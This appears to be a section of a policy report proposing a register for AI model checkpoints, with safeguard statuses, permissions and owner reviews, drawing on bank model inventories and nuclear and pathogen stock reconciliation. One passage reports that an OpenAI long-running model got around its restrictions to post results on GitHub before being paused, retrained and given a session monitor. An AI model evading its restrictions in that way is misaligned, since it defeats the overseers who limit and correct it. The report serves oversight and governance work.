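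In the example family, this could go wrong because the helpful-only model came directly from the base model, while candidate A also went through reinforcement learning in run 12 and may have become more capable. Evaluators could check by giving both models harmless tasks that need the same skills, such as finding mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures. If candidate A did better, they would need to make a new helpful-only version from it. Even that version might not show everything candidate A can do, since Anthropic found that its helpful-only model occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks.

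The distilled model learned from the outputs of run 12's last checkpoint. If evaluators have tested that checkpoint for dangerous abilities, the results can probably serve as an upper limit for the smaller model, though it still needs a short test in each dangerous field to catch exceptions like Haiku's. The smaller model's refusals need a full test, because a distilled model learns to refuse by imitating examples of refusal, and a team that wanted a good coding assistant may have included very few.

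The 4-bit copy is the variant closest to candidate A. Rounding the weights is unlikely to add a dangerous ability, so candidate A's results on dangerous-capability tests can carry over to the copy. The safeguard tests are worth repeating because even a small drop in refusals can matter. If candidate A refuses 990 out of 1,000 harmful requests and the copy refuses 970, the refusal rate falls only from 99% to 97%, but the number of harmful requests answered triples from 10 to 30.

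The same caution applies to ordinary fine-tuning, which Qi and colleagues found can damage safety by accident. The long-running agent started from the same checkpoint as candidate A and then had weeks of different training. It may still refuse harmful requests as reliably as candidate A, but candidate A's test results are not evidence that it does.

### Four values for safeguard status

Safeguard status summarizes which protections apply to a variant and whether current tests support them. An entry should give a separate status for each safeguard, because a helpful-only model may have no refusal training but a well-tested monitor.

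| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Absent | The safeguard has never applied to this checkpoint in this setup |
| Present but untested | The safeguard applies, but no current result covers it |
| Tested | A current result covers this version of the safeguard on this checkpoint |
| Withdrawn | The developer once relied on the safeguard and has stopped, because it failed or somebody removed it |

If an entry describes a safeguard as "tested", it should link that word to the score, because otherwise a filter that stopped 60% of attacks would look the same as one that stopped 99.9%.

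The status has to cover the setup as well as the weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one place and "more permissive safeguards" in another. The first description probably refers to the version used in tests and the second to the product for approved customers. An engineer deciding how to run the model would need to know which safeguards were on in each case.

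Adding a safeguard changes its status from absent to present but untested, and a completed test changes it to tested. The status returns to untested when the test result expires or when someone changes the weights or the safeguard's software. A serious failure or a decision to switch the safeguard off changes the status to withdrawn. After a repair, the status should return to untested because the developer does not yet know whether the repair worked.

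Safeguards can change after a model's release. Anthropic updated its card for Fable 5 after replacing the first version of a safeguard against using the model to develop other frontier models. The new version passes such requests to an Opus model. Anthropic also removed a footnote about how models behaved under the old version because it was no longer relevant. A register would keep the old results with the old safeguard and initially list the new one as untested.

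### OpenAI's paused long-running model

OpenAI's long-running model, which got around its restrictions to post results on GitHub, is a good example of these four values because OpenAI described the whole sequence in July 2026. The company did not use these terms, but its account fits them fairly well.

OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to the model after it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. At that point, a registry entry could truthfully have listed the model's training to respect restrictions as "tested". The model then behaved in unwanted ways, and the incidents showed that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed important failures. OpenAI paused access, and the correct status for that training would then have been "withdrawn".

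The retrained checkpoint needed a new entry listing its extra training and the new session monitor as present but untested. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, these safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The entry could then list both safeguards as tested, with the replays as evidence, and OpenAI restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

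OpenAI made the first version of the new safeguards deliberately strict and has since adjusted them to interrupt people less often. If the rule about changed software were applied literally, the monitor would count as untested after every adjustment, and staff would keep losing access. A developer could avoid this by automatically rerunning the replayed situations as a standard test after each change. The monitor would keep its tested status as long as it passed.

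The entry should record permission to use a model separately from the status of its safeguards. OpenAI restored access only to a limited group, and the replays would not have justified opening the model to everyone. A developer may also have reasons to suspend a model whose safeguards all work, such as an investigation into its users.

### Permitted users, uses, tools and dates

The permission part of an entry records a decision that someone has already made. The field for permitted users should identify a group whose membership the company can look up, because "the safety team" may mean different people a year later. The field for permitted uses should be a short list of approved purposes, with everything else prohibited by default. This list should also cover uses of the model's outputs. Otherwise, an engineer could reasonably believe that approval to run a helpful-only model included approval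 to train other models on its outputs.

The tools field matters because the tests covered only certain tools. If evaluators tested a model with only web search and a calculator, permission to use it with the company's source code would go beyond the evidence. The entry could allow more tools for a stated reason, but the person approving them should be able to see that the tests didn't cover them.

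Every permission for a high-risk model needs an expiry date no later than those of the tests and safeguards it depends on. If a project runs until December but the monitor's test result expires in September, the permission should expire in September too, unless somebody renews the test. Two respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey already grant only temporary access to helpful-only models, so requiring an end date would not be unusual.

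### How a serving system could use the entry

A serving system is the software that loads a model and passes requests to it. As it loads the weights, it could compute their hash and search the register for a matching entry. If it found none, it would not start. If it found one, it would compare the user, stated purpose, tools, safeguards and date with the entry, and start only if they all matched. The error message should give the reason and name someone who can correct the entry, since a researcher on a deadline who gets an unexplained error will look for a way around the check.

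The system would need to repeat the check while a model was running, because an agent that started work the day before its permission expired could otherwise continue for weeks. The developer would also have to decide what to do if the register is unavailable. One option is to block new jobs but let existing ones continue for a few hours, so that a brief fault doesn't stop work across the company.

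OpenAI has done something similar with Astra. It introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. It also paused jobs that did not comply with its new safeguards until teams had corrected them. The example shows that a company under commercial pressure will sometimes stop valuable work over an unmet requirement, although OpenAI does not describe the check as a search in a register.

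Some models have to run before their entries are complete. A training run must be able to restart from its latest checkpoint, which has only a minimal record, and evaluators can't test a model without running it. The developer could allow these two uses automatically, with no access to outside tools. A dishonest user could still state a false purpose, and someone able to copy the file to another machine could avoid the serving system. The check would mostly prevent honest mistakes, such as the engineer's assumption that being able to open a folder meant being allowed to use what was in it.

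### A complete entry for a helpful-only model

The invented entry below is for the helpful-only variant from the abandoned six-week trial, which ran from 2 March to 13 April 2026. The permission ended with the trial, although the test of the model's virology knowledge remained current until September. The entry also includes a carried-over result on hacking and the reason for accepting it. If the engineer tried to load the model a year later to generate training data, the serving system would block the attempt because the permission had expired and the entry prohibits that use.

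```yaml
entry: helpful-only-2
hash: sha256:41be...
file: run 7, checkpoint 50
legal_model: example family
purpose: measure how much AI helps people with virology protocols

lineage:
  parent: base model (sha256:77a0...)
  run_record: run-07
  models_that_supplied_data_or_scores: none

tests:
  - id: T-118
    test: virology troubleshooting, version 2
    checkpoint: sha256:41be...
    date: 2026-03-01
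    evaluator: internal biology evaluation team
    prompts: system prompt P-12, task instructions V-4
    tools: web search, Python
    sampling: temperature 1.0, 5 attempts per question, mean score
    compute: high reasoning effort, 200,000 tokens per attempt
    safeguards_on: session monitor only
    result: 54% of 300 questions, margin of error 3 points
    refusals: 1% of attempts, counted as wrong
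    level_of_concern: 31%
    expires: 2026-09-01

  - id: T-121
    test: session monitor, 400 staged misuse attempts
    checkpoint: sha256:41be...
    date: 2026-03-01
    evaluator: internal security team
    prompts: system prompt P-12, misuse scripts M-2
    tools: web search, Python
    sampling: temperature 1.0, 1 attempt per script
    compute: high reasoning effort, 200,000 tokens per attempt
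    safeguards_on: session monitor only
    result: monitor flagged 388 of 400 attempts (97%)
    refusals: none
    expires: 2026-06-01

carried_over_results:
  - original_test: T-097, hacking tasks, long-running agent
    conclusion: below the developer's level of concern
    reason: >
      The agent scored higher on every coding and security test
      given to both models, had more tools and compute, and
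      refused none of the tasks in T-097.
    approved_by: head of cybersecurity evaluations
    expires: 2026-06-15

safeguards:
  refusal_training: absent
  input_and_output_filters: absent
  session_monitor: tested (T-121)

permission:
  users: group virology-trial-2026 (14 staff, 60 participants)
  uses: supervised sessions of the virology trial
  prohibited: all other uses, including generating training data
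  tools: web search, Python
  starts: 2026-03-02
  expires: 2026-04-13
  approved_by: head of safety evaluations

history:
  - 2026-02-26: minimal record created by training software
  - 2026-03-01: full entry written, monitor changed to tested
  - 2026-03-02: permission started
  - 2026-04-13: permission expired, no renewal requested
  - 2026-06-01: T-121 expired, monitor changed to untested
  - 2026-06-15: carried-over hacking result expired
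  - 2026-09-01: T-118 expired
```

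## Assigning owners, risk tiers and review dates: the example of bank model inventories

The entry for the abandoned helpful-only model names nobody who had to notice or act when the model's permission and test results all expired during 2026. The head of safety evaluations approved the trial, but approving it does not make that person responsible for the model afterward. Bank supervisors have worked on the same problem for at least 15 years. They ask banks to give each model an owner, a risk rating and a date for its next review.

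### What banks put in a model inventory

Most bank models are far smaller than frontier AI models. A typical one estimates how likely a borrower is to default, or how much a portfolio could lose in a bad week. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. It defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs, so even a sound model can be risky if somebody uses it for the wrong purpose.

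The guidance, known by its reference numbers SR 11-7 and OCC 2011-12, asked banks to maintain a firm-wide inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. A central list helps a bank judge its models together as well as one at a time. Several models may share an assumption or use each other's outputs, so one mistake can affect all of them.

Listing models in development gives reviewers time to examine them before anybody relies on them. As for retired models, the UK's bank supervisor suggests that knowing why a model was retired can help the people who build the next one, and that the old model can serve as a check on its successor.

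The 2011 guidance also required banks to list a variation of a model as a separate model, and cross-reference the related ones, if the variation needed its own validation (an expert check that the model works as intended). This is similar to the tiered rule for the example family.

### The 2026 replacement and generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded OCC 2011-12 and the handbook that examiners had used on the same day.

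The new text is shorter and less demanding. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic like that found in spreadsheets. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They describe an inventory of models in development or in use as common industry practice, and no longer mention retired models. They have also dropped the minimum of one review a year. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

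The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI model remain covered. A bank that uses a chatbot should still decide on suitable controls for it, but the guidance does not specify them. The agencies said they would ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

In November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "super intelligence". The OCC suggests rating a system by the consequences of failure, its power to act and the degree of human oversight, more than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

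Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. It does describe what a bank's inventory might record about an agent, such as what the agent may do, which data and systems it can access, who owns it and where it came from. That list would suit an AI developer's long-running agent better than anything in the 2011 text.

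### The UK and Canadian versions

The UK rules are in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), which has applied since 17 May 2024 to banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Canada's version is *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). It takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers.

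| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies | April 2011 to April 2026 | From 17 April 2026 | From 17 May 2024 | From 1 May 2027 |
| Models in the inventory | In use, in development, recently retired | In use, in development | In use, in development, retired | In use, recently retired |
| AI | Not mentioned | Covered, except generative and agentic AI | Covered if it meets the definition of a model | Covered |
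| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model | Depends on the model's tier | Depends on the model's risk rating |

The UK definition of a model fits generative AI better than either American definition because it allows qualitative output. The American definitions require quantitative estimates, and a chatbot's answer is usually not an estimate.

### Owners, reviewers and tiers

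OSFI sets out the fields most clearly. An institution should record six for every model it identifies: an ID, a name and description, a risk rating, an owner, a developer and an origin. If a model's risk is more than negligible, the institution should add eleven more, including the version, the data sources, the approved uses, the limitations, the people who reviewed and approved the model, and the dates of the last and next reviews.

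This is much like the split between minimal records and full entries. The main difference is that even OSFI's short record has an owner and a risk rating. An AI developer could add both with almost no extra work, because the training software could copy them from the run's settings into each file's minimal record. The rating would be provisional, which OSFI also allows for new models.

The Prudential Regulation Authority makes model owners accountable for monitoring a model's performance, assigning it to the right tier, getting it validated and keeping its inventory entry accurate. Users have a separate duty to stay within the model's intended purpose. If the abandoned helpful-only model had belonged to a British bank, its owner and the engineer who used it to generate training data would both have been accountable for failing in these duties.

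Reviewers should be independent. Under the 2011 guidance, validators generally had no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in the result. The agencies wanted "effective challenge", which requires the right incentives, competence and influence. An expert who can't delay a launch lacks influence, and one whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives. The 2026 text keeps effective challenge but puts less weight on separate departments, since the quality of a review depends more on its rigour than on where the reviewer sits in the organisation. That seems fair, although outsiders can check departmental separation far more easily than rigour.

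Tiers determine how much work a bank does on each model. The Prudential Regulation Authority bases them on materiality (how much depends on the model) and complexity. The 2026 US guidance bases materiality on a model's purpose and on how much the bank's decisions depend on it. A bank may need to do little more with an immaterial model than identify it and watch for changes that would make it material.

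Banks can also ask owners to confirm at set intervals that their entries are still correct (attestation). This takes little effort but catches only some mistakes, because an owner who has forgotten a model will not mention it. OSFI therefore expects institutions to survey their staff and departments for unlisted models, and the 2011 guidance called for internal auditors to assess whether the inventory was complete. An AI developer can also compare the register with the files in storage.

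### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

There is little public evidence on how well bank inventories work. Large banks have hundreds or thousands of models but rarely publish a count, and US examination findings are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often examiners find models missing. Supervisors ask for surveys and audits, which suggests that they expect gaps but doesn't show how large the gaps are.

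The best-documented failure of a bank model occurred at JPMorgan, whose Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012 in the London Whale affair. JPMorgan published an investigation in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published another that March. Both examined the office's new value-at-risk model, which estimated how much a portfolio could lose in a day. Losses should have exceeded the estimate on only about one day in twenty.

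The office had breached its value-at-risk limit in January 2012. At the end of that month it switched to the new model, and its reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. Staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets, copying data from one to the next by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the spreadsheet gave 2 divided by 10, or 0.2, instead of 2 divided by 5, or 0.4. The mistake probably halved the model's measure of volatility.

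An inventory alone would not have prevented this, because the bank knew the model existed and its model review group had approved it. The 2011 guidance, issued nine months earlier, had warned that spreadsheets were particularly prone to model risk. It had also recommended testing an adjusted model alongside the original against actual results, which might have exposed the problem.

The review group had noticed that the manual process was prone to error, and made its approval subject to a plan to automate the calculation. According to JPMorgan's investigation, nobody checked whether the calculation had been automated. If the inventory had listed this condition with a deadline, and the approval had lapsed when the deadline passed, someone would have had to look at the spreadsheets again. The losses might still have happened, since the office also breached other risk limits and kept trading.

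An AI developer can copy this idea directly. For example, a reviewer might approve the long-running agent on condition that engineers fix its session monitor within 30 days. The register should then record the condition and the deadline, and the serving system should stop loading the agent on day 31 unless the reviewer has confirmed the repair.

### Owners, tiers and dates for the nine versions

Suppose the developer of the example family reviews its nine full entries on 1 March 2026. It places each version in one of three tiers, based on the harm that could follow if somebody stole or misused the version or if the version acted against the developer. It reviews tier 1 versions every three months, tier 2 every six months and tier 3 once a year.

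| Version | Owner | Reviewer | Tier | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Head of pretraining | Security team | 1 | 1 June 2026 |
| 3 helpful-only models | Lead of the project using each one | Security team | 1 | 1 June 2026 |
| Long-running agent | Head of agent research | Safety evaluation team | 1 | 1 June 2026 |
| 2 release candidates | Product lead | Safety evaluation team | 2 | 1 September 2026 |
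| 2 distilled models | Head of the distillation team | Safety evaluation team | 3 | 1 March 2027 |

Tier 1 contains the five versions that are more capable than the public product or have fewer safeguards. The release candidates are nearly as capable as the agent, but they have tested safeguards and one is already public. The distilled models are weaker.

The safety evaluation team does not review the helpful-only models because it is their main user. This exposes a weakness in the sample entry, where the head of safety evaluations approved a trial that people in the same department may have wanted to run. The developer could keep that approval but require a review from the security team first. The entry would then gain these lines:

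```yaml
owner: lead of the virology trial
backup_owner: head of safety evaluations
reviewer: security team
tier: 1
conditions: none
last_attestation: 2026-03-01
last_review: 2026-03-01
next_review: 2026-06-01
```

When the trial lead resigns, the backup owner, the head of safety evaluations, takes responsibility until somebody names a replacement. On 1 June, seven weeks after the permission expired, the security team would find a tier 1 model with no current use and ask its owner why the company still had it. The engineer would not have found it until the following year.

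A review date should never extend a test result, so a release candidate's safeguard results may expire well before its next review.

The reviewers' workload depends on how long each review takes, and the hours below are assumptions. They cover reading test results, questioning the owner, checking permissions and writing up a decision, but not running the tests.

| Tier | Versions | Hours for the first review | Later reviews per year | Hours for each later review | Total hours in the first year |
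|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 16 | 520 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 24 |
| All | 9 | | | | 624 |

At 1,700 working hours a year, this is a little over a third of one person's time. If the developer treated all nine versions as tier 1, the total would be 936 hours, so tiering saves a third of the work. Owners would spend much less time than reviewers. If each attestation takes half an hour and they complete one per version each quarter, owners would spend 18 hours a year on all nine versions.

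The estimate depends heavily on how fast the models change. If the agent's team updates it every week, and one update in four differs enough to need a new full entry, there would be 13 more first reviews a year. At 40 hours each, they would take another 520 hours, as much as the whole of tier 1, even if each new version replaced the last. A developer with ten active families and several fast-changing agents would need a sizeable review department with enough technical skill to argue with the people building the models.

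### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

The most obvious difficulty is the pace of change, because most bank models don't get a new version every day. OSFI does list modifications, significant data changes and poor performance as reasons for a new review, and it anticipates models that keep changing their own parameters. The 2026 US guidance lets a bank use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, provided that the bank tells the people affected about the model's limitations and considers restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. An AI company racing its competitors could describe almost every internal deployment as urgent. If it adopts this rule, it should give each exception an end date and count how many it grants.

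Bank models also have clearer purposes. Validators can check a model that predicts defaults by comparing its forecasts with what borrowers did. Nobody can validate a general-purpose checkpoint this way, because it has no single purpose. Reviewers can still judge whether it is suitable for a particular use, such as supervised sessions in a virology trial, which is another reason to make permission specific to a use. Banks seem to be meeting the same difficulty, since the OCC's new framework also assesses each use of an AI system.

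Copying the banks' definition of risk would be a more serious mistake. A bank model does harm when people act on its outputs, so an unused one is close to harmless, and the 2026 guidance loses little by leaving out retired models. But a helpful-only model is still worth stealing even if nobody uses it. If an AI developer based its tiers on use, as banks largely do, the abandoned model would have dropped to the lowest tier the day the trial ended. The developer should instead keep a version in its tier for as long as the file exists, unless new evidence shows it is less dangerous than the developer thought.

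Banks also have supervisors who can inspect them. According to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), US examiners have begun asking about AI in routine examinations. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use. The EU's AI Office can demand information from AI developers, but no authority routinely examines their internal models as examiners do a bank's.

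Bank supervision also has limits. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* says the Senate Banking Committee's leading Democrat has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks formally. Since April, US banks have also been free to depart from the model guidance without being criticised for that alone. Most large banks will probably keep their inventories anyway, because they already have the staff and software and need the lists to run their businesses. But they built those inventories during 15 years in which an examiner might ask to see them. An AI developer starting now would have to pay for reviewers, and let them delay its projects, without that pressure.

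## Checking the register against the copies that exist: lessons from nuclear and pathogen stocks

To find a checkpoint that has no entry in the register and no owner, a developer has to search its storage and compare the results with the register, a process known as reconciliation. Asking owners to confirm their entries would miss such a checkpoint. Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories have checked their stocks in a similar way for decades. They have rules for deciding when a mismatch is serious, and some of their failures closely resemble what could go wrong with a collection of checkpoints.

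### The nuclear balance equation

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into material balance areas, such as a storage vault or a group of connected tanks. The European Nuclear Society's *Material balance area* defines each one as an area where the operator must be able to determine how much material every transfer moves in or out, and how much is inside.

Staff weigh or sample the material at fixed measurement points, such as the dock where containers arrive. Their records give the book inventory, the amount that should be in the area. At set intervals they also take a physical inventory, which means measuring what is actually there. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* defines the inventory difference (ID) as the gap between the two:

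ID = BI + A − R − EI

BI is the beginning inventory, A is additions, R is removals (including waste and leaks to the environment) and EI is the ending inventory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, calls the same quantity "material unaccounted for".

Suppose an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. The book inventory is 110 kg. If staff find only 108 kg, the equation gives 100 + 50 − 40 − 108 = 2 kg unaccounted for.

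The operator then corrects the books, and 108 kg becomes the next period's beginning inventory. This keeps an old discrepancy from distorting every later balance, but it also removes the missing 2 kg from the calculation. The operator therefore needs a separate record of past differences, or a series of small losses could go unnoticed.

Whether a 2 kg difference is a problem depends partly on the form of the material. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Material Unaccounted For* distinguishes countable items from bulk material. If an area holds only sealed fuel rods, the difference should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. If it holds liquids or powders, some difference is normal because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to the inside of pipes.

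### Whether 2 kg is alarming

For bulk material, the operator estimates the standard error of the inventory difference, which is roughly the difference that measurement error alone would typically produce. A difference of 2 kg is unremarkable if the standard error is 1 kg, but measurement error is very unlikely to explain it if the standard error is 0.2 kg.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a numerical test to check whether a plant's records match the material it holds, with figures that vary by the type and amount of material. In one version of the rule, reproduced by the legal site FindLaw, a plant must take a physical inventory at least every nine months and report any difference from its records that exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed minimum weight. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets that minimum at 200 grams for research operations with plutonium.

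An operator with poor instruments could pass this test because a large standard error would allow a large difference. The rule therefore also requires a report if the standard error exceeds 0.125% of the active inventory. The active inventory is the sum of all four amounts in the equation, leaving out any quantity that appears twice because of a single measurement. In the example it is 100 + 50 + 40 + 108 = 298 kg, so the limit is about 0.37 kg. Three times this is 1.12 kg, so a plant just inside the limit would have to report the missing 2 kg. A plant with a standard error of 1 kg would instead have to report that its standard error is over the limit.

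The test can still miss a theft. If measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard error of 0.37 kg, a theft of 1.12 kg would trigger a report only about half the time, and a theft of 0.37 kg about 2% of the time. The rules for research operations also require operators to examine cumulative differences, which makes repeated small thefts harder to hide.

In 2005, accounting staff at THORP, a plant that reprocessed used nuclear fuel at Sellafield in Britain, noticed that a large amount of material was missing. A camera inspection in April found that the cause was a leak, not theft. A broken pipe had spilled about 83,000 litres of acid, containing roughly 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, into a sealed concrete cell. The leak had probably begun the previous year, and plant staff had overlooked earlier warning signs. The accounts showed that material was missing, but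 someone had to look inside the cell to learn why.

### What US laboratories record about dangerous pathogens

Checkpoints can be counted, so pathogen samples may be a closer comparison than tanks of plutonium. The US government keeps a list of "select agents", the viruses, bacteria and toxins it considers most dangerous to people, animals or plants. Any laboratory that holds them must register and keep an inventory.

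The Code of Federal Regulations' *Records* requires a laboratory to record the name and strain of each agent in long-term storage, the quantity acquired, the source and the date. The laboratory must also record the building, room and freezer, who took the agent out and returned it, what they used it for, and what finally happened to it. If a toxin is destroyed, the record must include the amount, the date and the person responsible. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual*, a laboratory is accountable for every vial listed under an identification number, so it can't treat a box of vials as a single item.

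Only people with government approval and a legitimate reason may have access to the agents. Approval follows an FBI security risk assessment and lasts up to three years. The laboratory keeps a list of approved people and logs each entry to the areas where it holds the agents.

Moving a biological agent to another laboratory requires a separate authorisation. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the authorisation lasts 30 days and becomes void as soon as any fact behind it changes. The recipient has to confirm the delivery, so both laboratories have a record of it. A developer could apply the same rule when a team asks to copy a helpful-only model to another cluster, so that the team can't use an old approval to make a new copy months later.

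The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* requires laboratories to record all their regulated toxins, including working stock, with the current quantity in each vial, but only those regulated microbes held in long-term storage. The rules probably differ because microbes grow. The amount in a working culture changes from day to day, and somebody could grow a new stock from a tiny sample without noticeably reducing the old one.

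### The unlisted samples at Fort Detrick

In January 2009, a spot check at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, found 20 samples of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus in a box that should have held 16. The laboratory was already under scrutiny because the FBI had named one of its researchers as the main suspect in the anthrax letters of 2001. Discover reported that the laboratory suspended most research so that staff could count everything.

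The dispute behind the suspension was about what a complete inventory meant. Laboratory officials had thought it was enough to find every item listed in their database. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*, the Army also wanted every item in the laboratory to be listed in the database. A laboratory could pass the first test even if its freezers held thousands of unlisted vials.

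*Inventory Uncovers 9,200 More Pathogens* (Hernandez, 2009) reports that staff spent four months going through about 335 freezers and refrigerators and found 9,220 samples that were not in the database. The database had listed about 66,000 items, roughly seven for every unlisted sample.

Most of the extra samples came from researchers who had retired or moved away, some of them decades earlier. CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab* mentions serum from Korean War-era patients. In a memo written before the search, the laboratory's commander had predicted extra samples because of accounting errors, transcription errors and stocks that nobody had reassigned when an employee left. Scientific American's *Army anthrax lab suspends research to inventory its germs* (2009) quotes the memo.

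The search could not establish whether anything had been stolen over the years, because nobody would notice the loss of a vial that had never been listed. Even the loss of a listed vial can be hard to explain. In 2008 a scientist at the same laboratory had found some of the encephalitis virus missing while checking samples inherited from two former colleagues. The laboratory believed that a freezer breakdown had destroyed it. Army investigators found no evidence of a crime, but their inquiry was still formally open the following year, when a dated note about the freezer might have settled the matter quickly.

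### Smallpox in a shared cold room

On 1 July 2014, a Food and Drug Administration scientist who was preparing to move out of a building on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) found 12 cardboard boxes in the corner of a cold room. The boxes belonged to somebody else and held 327 glass vials, six of them labeled as smallpox virus. Tests later confirmed the labels, according to Bernard's *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel*, written by a panel that NIH appointed. Since the eradication of smallpox, the virus was supposed to exist at only two sites in the world, one in the United States and one in Russia.

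The labels dated the vials to between about 1946 and 1964, before the building was completed in 1968. Investigators could not establish who had made them or when they had arrived (FDA, 2016). The scientist had used the cold room since 1992 and remembered that it was not empty even then.

The FDA identified three main causes. The owners of the vials had left without destroying them or handing them over. Several laboratories shared the cold room, but no single person was responsible for its contents. The agency had also missed obvious occasions for a full search in 1980, when the world's smallpox stocks were consolidated at a few sites, and in 2003, when the select-agent programme began.

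Its staff then handled the discovery badly. About five hours passed before anyone contacted the official responsible for select agents at NIH, and a manager carried the vials to another building in a cardboard box. The authorities eventually destroyed 211 of the 327 vials and kept the other 116 for research.

The FDA now requires departing scientists to transfer or destroy their samples, and it makes one named person responsible for each storage unit, including shared ones. It also searched all its storage areas, including those where it did not expect to find anything dangerous. The Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel's *Guidance on the Inventory of Biological Material* (2024) recommends similar inventories for biological materials in general.

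The same thing could easily happen on an AI company's shared research cluster. Each team might assume the old folders belonged to another team, and the company might not discover that some of them held helpful-only models until it closed the cluster.

### A search procedure for checkpoints

A company has to start the search from a list of places where copies could be, rather than from the register, or it will repeat Fort Detrick's mistake. The list should include training clusters, research servers, cloud accounts, backups and the folders of former staff. Storage bills are a good way to find accounts the security team doesn't know about.

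Software can then scan each place for large files and for files in the formats engineers usually use to save weights. It also needs to look inside compressed archives and find adapters, which a search by size can miss because they are small. It hashes each file it finds and looks for the hash in the register. Encrypting a file changes its hash, so a trusted machine has to decrypt encrypted weights before hashing them.

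An account that can read every model in the company would be very attractive to an intruder. The machines that already hold the files should therefore do the hashing and send back only each file's hash, size and location. This is also faster. If the developer has 1,000 checkpoints of one terabyte each, a single machine hashing one gigabyte per second would take nearly 12 days, while a hundred such machines working in parallel would take about three hours.

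Staff also create and delete checkpoints during a search. If they create 300 and delete 1,400 in a quarter, the register changes about 19 times a day, and a three-day search would produce dozens of false mismatches. Fort Detrick dealt with this by suspending research. An AI company would be very reluctant to do that, but it can record when it scanned each location and compare the results with the register as it stood then.

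| Mismatch | Possible explanations | First steps |
|---|---|---|
| A file has no record | Unusual training software, a change of format, deliberate concealment | Restrict access, save the access logs, identify the parent model |
| A record has no file | Unlogged deletion, disk failure, a move to an unsearched place, sabotage | Check backups and deletion logs, widen the search |
| A file matches a record marked "deleted" | Failed deletion, forgotten copy | Reopen the record, look for other copies |
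| A registered file is in an unapproved place | A copy made for convenience, preparation for theft | Restrict access, save the access logs, ask the owner |

Under the US rules, an item in the wrong location is enough to raise an alarm at some nuclear plants, even if nothing is missing.

Until somebody identifies an unregistered file, the developer should treat it as a model in tier 1, the most dangerous category. The person who finds the file needs to know whom to call and should leave it where it is, because deleting it would destroy the best evidence of what it was and where it came from.

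Between full searches, the developer can run spot checks. It can choose register entries at random and look for the files, which will reveal missing checkpoints, or choose storage folders at random and look for the entries, which will reveal unregistered ones. Spot checks are good at exposing widespread errors but can easily miss rare ones. If 13% of the files in storage have no record, a random sample of 20 files will include at least one of them about 94% of the time. But if only two of 1,000 registered files are missing, a random sample of 100 entries has just a 19% chance of including either.

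Archived checkpoints need a full count less often. Laboratories may seal a container with tamper-proof tape after counting its contents, then check only the seal during their own audits. The Federal Select Agent Program adds that government inspectors can still require a laboratory to open the container and count every vial. A developer could lock an archive against changes and sign the list of hashes. Routine checks would then cover only the lock and the signature, with an occasional full recount.

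### One quarter in the example family

Suppose the developer starts a quarter with all 2,125 files in the example family registered. During the quarter it creates 300 checkpoints and deletes 1,400. The register should then list 1,025 files, but the search finds 1,031.

| | Files |
|---|---|
| Registered at the start | 2,125 |
| Created and registered | +300 |
| Deleted, according to the register | −1,400 |
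| **Expected** | **1,025** |
| Registered but missing | −2 |
| Found but unregistered | +8 |
| **Found** | **1,031** |

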